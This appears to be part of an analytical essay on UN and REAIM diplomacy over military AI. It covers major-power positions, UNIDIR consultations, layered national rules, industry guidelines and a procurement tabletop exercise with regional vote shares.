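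The United States has resisted other UN talks on the subject too. In 2026 it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states, and the commission then met only informally. It has also suspended work on its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Vestner and Cleobury think the current administration would almost certainly stay out of a UN process on military AI. They add that it has not rejected REAIM in the same way, which is an argument for keeping the summits.

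Russia takes nearly the opposite position. The summits' hosts did not invite it because of its invasion of Ukraine. In Geneva it called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions. It said it would accept a UN dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. Russia's complaint about REAIM isn't merely an excuse, since some participants told Afina similar things about invitations and Western leadership. But consensus would let Russia block any result, as it blocked stronger language on LAWS in November.

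Russia suggested the Disarmament Commission as the venue. Vestner and Cleobury call the suggestion perhaps mischievous, because the United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally.

China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supports a new UN process, though Vestner and Cleobury expect it to be wary of moving quickly towards anything that would limit its military advantages. So the UN has a better chance than REAIM of engaging Russia and China, while REAIM may have a better chance with the United States. Keeping both venues gives each of the three somewhere to talk without bringing them together.

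### One forum or several

Vestner and Cleobury make the best case against leaving the discussion spread across different forums. They argue that many overlapping initiatives cause confusion, scatter effort and lose momentum. They prefer an open-ended working group that would focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, and produce recommendations. They would keep the summits, which could give countries in the Global South better access to the companies that build the technology, but the working group would be the main forum.

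This argument is fairly close to Afina's position. She was optimistic about multiple processes on the condition that they were coordinated effectively, and Vestner and Cleobury are in effect arguing that they are not. Her own reports contain evidence for this. Participants in both rounds asked for clarity about how the various forums relate to one another, and governments with few diplomats said they could not follow them all.

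A new working group would also have problems. Vestner and Cleobury acknowledge that states are tired of such groups after recent ones on cyber, outer space and biological weapons. They suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, but that rule would be a serious drawback, given how consensus has hampered the LAWS talks. A group that voted could at least adopt recommendations, although the strongest military powers might ignore them.

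### The third resolution

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean draft resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour. The first two drafts received 165 and 166 votes in the same committee. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

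Vestner and Cleobury had expected many states to wait for the November decision on the LAWS talks before committing to a new process, but the committee went ahead three weeks before that decision. A structured dialogue sounds more substantial than a single informal meeting, but it may not be the working group that many states wanted in June. How much it can achieve will depend largely on how often it meets and whether it can make recommendations.

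It will also add to a crowded calendar, since the Nairobi summit already falls between the expert group's two sessions on LAWS in 2027.

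## Who takes part, and what they need to take part

Many governments lack the staff, money or technical advice to prepare for a UN meeting, so only a few may contribute even when it is open to every member state. Afina calls governance inclusive when states from every region, companies, researchers and civil society can contribute to the rules as well as attend the meetings. She and Persi Paoli write in their 2025 policy note that this engagement must be "meaningful and carefully designed" so that those who must apply the rules can do so. In *Benchmark I*, their 2026 report on a 2025 UNIDIR conference, Afina and Mannsperger add that countries with advanced technology should not lead the discussion alone.

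### Attending and contributing

Participants in the 2025 consultations described what stops people from contributing. At the Asia-Pacific meeting, they said that the Pacific Islands were underrepresented and that research institutions were short of money. In Latin America and the Caribbean, participants saw no established community of experts, and some governments there mostly consult their own defence colleges. One suggestion was that governments give organisers the names of their national experts, which would cost almost nothing.

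The regions disagreed on how much influence people outside government should have. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East insisted that states are the main actors, since government agencies do much of the region's research, and they worried about the growing power of large technology companies. Participants elsewhere were more comfortable with governments setting rules, companies explaining what the technology can do, and researchers and civil society checking progress. Afina reports both views without choosing between them.

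Wider participation can also slow agreement. Afina and Persi Paoli accept that limiting a meeting to states can sometimes help it make progress, but they say this also narrows the range of views. At the 2025 conference, the Russian expert Vadim Kozyulin argued for including more states for a different reason: states left out of a negotiation keep both the incentive and the standing to contest its result. Russia had an obvious interest in this argument, because the REAIM hosts had not invited it. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a state inside a consensus negotiation can do more damage to a text than one complaining from outside, as the GGE's last sessions showed.

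### Calls for views

Written submissions let the UN collect expertise without everyone having to attend its meetings. Afina and Persi Paoli like this format because it lets businesses and laboratories go into technical detail and makes them think about how their daily work relates to governance. They also see the published submissions as a directory of experts, including experts from the Global South, whom governments can invite to later meetings.

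Afina and Persi Paoli point out that parts of the technical community never hear about these calls, and that organisations in the Global South that do hear about them often lack the capacity to respond. Under resolution 79/239, any submission from outside government had to be in English. The call under the 2023 resolution on LAWS kept submissions in their original language, which lets more people contribute, though fewer can read the result. Afina and Persi Paoli also find too little transparency about how far outside submissions, which the UN prints in an annex, influence the final report.

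They published this in May 2025, a month before the Secretary-General's report on military AI. The report supported part of it, since Microsoft was the only company in the annex. Poor publicity may not fully explain this, because a defence company could have known about the call and preferred not to discuss its products publicly.

The UN could address the criticism about transparency with fairly little work by stating which submissions it relied on for each point. But governments might object if a company's opinion appeared beside theirs with the same weight.

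### RAISE and its six themes

UNIDIR's own attempt at a better arrangement is the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which first met in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. It brings together people from all the UN's regional groups, including nationals of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, set out the six priorities that the first meeting identified:

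- knowledge and capacity-building
- trust-building
- the human element
- data practices
- life cycle management
- destabilisation

These are headings rather than proposals, but a mixed group can use them to find problems that diplomats alone would miss. At the 2025 conference, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University described unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts in which the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. Chinese has a single term for "AI safety" and "AI security", and the delegations also used "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that a shared glossary has to come before agreement on rules.

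The term "human element" causes similar problems because lawyers, engineers and officials mean different things by it. Giving her own legal view at the conference, Afina noted an argument that existing humanitarian law contains "no specific and precise obligation" for a human element. On this view, what matters is how human involvement contributes to compliance with the law. Many states instead assume that compliance is impossible without human control or supervision.

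The six themes have since reappeared in much of UNIDIR's work. They formed the agenda for the 2025 conference, and three of them were topics at the round tables that followed the regional consultations. UNIDIR convened the original roundtable, planned the later meetings around its results and wrote the reports, so the repetition does not independently confirm that the priorities are right.

### Rules at three levels

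Afina and Persi Paoli think no single set of rules can be both technically detailed and practical for everyone. They therefore want broad international principles, regional adaptation and national instructions. UNIDIR's road map used the same three levels two months later.

Much of what is needed at the national level already exists. In a separate note, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe tools for governing military technology that range from treaties to voluntary guidelines. Armed forces also have doctrines, procurement rules, standard operating procedures, logbooks and after-action reports, which they could apply to AI as they stand or adapt. For example, someone investigating a strike would need a logbook entry recording which data an officer saw before approving it.

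Afina and Persi Paoli suggest that a government could name one body to coordinate the oversight of military AI, much as the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to designate authorities with specific jobs, such as monitoring products on the market. The Act exempts military uses, so they use it only as a model. A defence ministry may be less willing than a software company to open its files to another agency.

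The weak point of the layered approach is that Afina and Persi Paoli don't say which rules belong at which level. They leave that question to states, along with how to treat dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI, but an army may use the same cloud service or image-recognition software as a business. Afina and Persi Paoli suggest that governments may have to rethink the separation between civilian and military AI.

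They are more sceptical about a military version of "CERN for AI", a proposed international research centre, named after the European physics laboratory, where states would develop AI together. Because military AI is so sensitive, they expect such a centre to have little influence on it. They see more room for cooperation on AI for disaster relief and for protecting civilians. Disaster relief looks easier, since software that protects civilians during an attack may need information about targets and weapons that armed forces keep secret.

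### National strategies

Governments need their own position before they can argue for it abroad, and some had held back from endorsing the REAIM documents because they had no national policy. Afina had already written UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) to help governments produce one. UNIDIR said at the time that most national AI policies barely mentioned security and defence or left them out, although the Secretary-General had urged states to develop strategies quickly. Officials from France, Kenya and Singapore spoke when Afina and Persi Paoli presented the draft in New York in October 2024.

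UNIDIR published the final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, two years later. It covers technical, legal and political considerations. UNIDIR credits it to Lopez Conte (2026) on its page so, unlike the draft, it should not count as Afina's own work.

Some governments had already acted. In the 2025 consultations, participants mentioned strategies from Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam, though some of these are general AI strategies that might not apply to the armed forces. Other participants described more specific measures. One country had set up a unit within its armed forces to check that military AI complies with humanitarian law, which probably does more for compliance than another strategy would.

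### What companies would have to do

Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad rather than build it. By the time such a state sees a product, the supplier has made many of the important decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog post *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) gives the example of a decision threshold, the point at which software classifies something as a target. If engineers lower the threshold, the system will miss fewer fighters but flag more civilians by mistake. In the UNIDIR commentary *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that states need a shared framework for company behaviour because companies make these choices long before deployment.

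Participants in the consultations wondered whether developers know which legal obligations bind their customers. They also said that large technology companies often have some programme for responsible AI, while specialised defence companies may not. Afina concludes from the meetings that people increasingly see structured engagement with industry as necessary for putting principles into practice. In 2024, states had generally only acknowledged that companies were important.

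At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) announced a framework for companies. UNIDIR said the framework "sets out" voluntary guidelines, but the project's page, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, describes the guidelines in the future tense. Afina and Mannsperger also call it a project to develop a framework. So the two organisations launched the drafting process in February, and companies did not yet have finished guidelines to follow.

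The page lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as early contributors. Others chose not to be listed. Contributing implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment, which makes companies easier to recruit but also lets them help write the guidelines and then ignore them. Microsoft's experience is useful, but the company also funds UNIDIR and has an interest in how demanding the guidelines are. Such interests are harder to judge for the unnamed contributors.

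*(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that a company's safeguards can add a layer of precaution but can't replace the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the Protocol's parties. Only some states carry out these reviews, and their quality varies a good deal. Where a government does no review, the supplier's safeguards may be the only check before a system reaches the battlefield, and the supplier is free to change them.

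Afina's report partly answers the objection that voluntary guidance doesn't bind anyone. Participants thought the market could come to expect openness about testing and legal compliance. A buyer can also write a voluntary standard into a contract, which legally obliges the supplier to meet it. This works best for buyers with money and lawyers. Participants warned that buyers in the Global South might have no effective way to bring a claim against a foreign supplier after an accident unless the contract settled liability in advance.

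Civil society groups want human rights law applied as well as humanitarian law. Human rights law covers privacy, discrimination and the right to a remedy, and it also applies in peacetime. Participants in Afina's round tables made a similar point about violence by gangs and insurgents that falls short of armed conflict. OHCHR's role in the industry framework partly meets this demand, and the framework will draw on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those principles don't bind companies either, but human rights treaties oblige states to protect people from abuse by third parties.

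### Buying a decision-support system

UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise at each of the 2025 consultations to find out which safeguards people would insist on in practice. Participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems. These were an electronic warfare system, a surveillance swarm of uncrewed craft, and a system to support commanders' decisions, including decisions to use force.

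UNIDIR offered ten measures that a buyer might demand. Three were regular reviews, one of legality, one of performance, and one by an independent third party of both performance and robustness. Two would give the buyer full control, one over maintenance and the other over decommissioning. The other five were access to pre-deployment information such as training data and test records, digital forensics, a supplier's duty to keep the system reliable, disclosure of newly found vulnerabilities, and a backdoor through which the supplier could monitor the system for vulnerabilities. Every participant voted for three measures for each system. State delegations took part alongside selected people from companies, universities and civil society.

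Attendance varied, so Afina compared shares instead of raw totals. She divided the votes for a measure in each region by all the votes that region cast for the system. An even spread would give each measure 10 per cent. No measure could get much more than 33 per cent, because each person had to choose three. These are some of the results for the decision-support system:

| Measure | Europe and North America | Asia-Pacific |
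|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 16–19% | 16–19% |
| Independent third-party review | 16.1% | 1.1% |
| Access to pre-deployment information | 3.2% | 14.7% |

Legal reviews also drew 16–19 per cent of the votes in the other three regions. If everyone used all three votes, roughly half the participants in each region chose legal reviews. Participants explained that a decision-support system can directly affect how commanders apply humanitarian law. For electronic warfare, they put more weight on maintenance and reliability.

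The sharp contrast between the two regions may come from very few people. The smallest number of votes that fits both percentages for Europe and North America is 31, or about ten people. For Asia-Pacific it is 95, or about 32 people. On those totals, one vote is 3.2 per cent in Europe and North America and 1.1 per cent in Asia-Pacific. Multiples of these totals would also fit, but Afina is right to warn that the figures indicate participants' preferences and do not represent regional positions.

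The figures also seem to conflict with her own summary. She writes that access to pre-deployment information drew consistently high shares across regions for this system, which is hard to reconcile with 3.2 per cent. She also describes support for third-party review as consistently lower across regions and technologies, yet in Europe and North America it drew about as much support as legal review. Elsewhere in the report she notes that region's openness to outside reviewers and links it to the way its governments work with companies. People there may have expected an outside auditor to examine the training data for them and, with only three votes, had reason not to ask for both.

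Participants who disliked third-party review were mostly worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the reviewer or giving the job to another government body or to parliament. In the West Asian and Middle Eastern meeting, where third-party review got almost no votes, many wanted full control of maintenance so that no outsider could interfere with a system near a sensitive border.

### Capacity

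In all the regions, many of those who asked for full control of maintenance admitted that their countries lacked the engineers to do it. A contract that hands maintenance to an army with nobody to retrain the software could make the system less safe. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, argues that capacity-building should therefore count as a way of reducing risk. Her list of what buyers need includes the ability to evaluate, supervise, audit and retire a system, and she thinks generic training is not enough.

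At the 2025 conference, Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry objected to programmes that teach only the dangers of military AI. He argued that they leave governments relying on other people's conclusions, and that sovereignty requires being able to judge the benefits as well. He also thought the main audience should be policymakers, commanders and diplomats rather than technical specialists. Training that audience suits a government preparing for negotiations, but it won't supply the engineers that participants said they lacked. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University asked for investment in data centres and digital infrastructure across Africa, which would be more expensive.

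Even a rich country has to do a lot of routine work before it can use military AI. The Dutch defence ministry told the conference that data governance is about 80 per cent of the effort of getting an AI system to work. The ministry started with logistics, where its records were already well organised, and left autonomous systems and military decision-making for later. A state that buys a finished targeting product during a crisis skips those steps.

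Participants in the consultations, rather than Afina, proposed a UN index of states' capacity and a neutral body to coordinate help. African participants wanted indices to reflect local problems such as missing data sets and poor access to technology. An index could show donors where money would do the most good. But an adversary could use a public ranking to learn which army can't secure its software, so governments might refuse to supply honest figures. They may be more willing to give them in confidence to a body that arranges assistance.

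Participants asked who should deliver these programmes now that governments are cutting international aid. A coordinating body would answer that question, and UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security is an obvious candidate because UNIDIR (2026) describes it as a global, permanent platform. The Centre would need to take some care to stay neutral, because some of its donors are governments whose companies export military technology. States that mainly buy such technology may prefer to get advice on purchases elsewhere.
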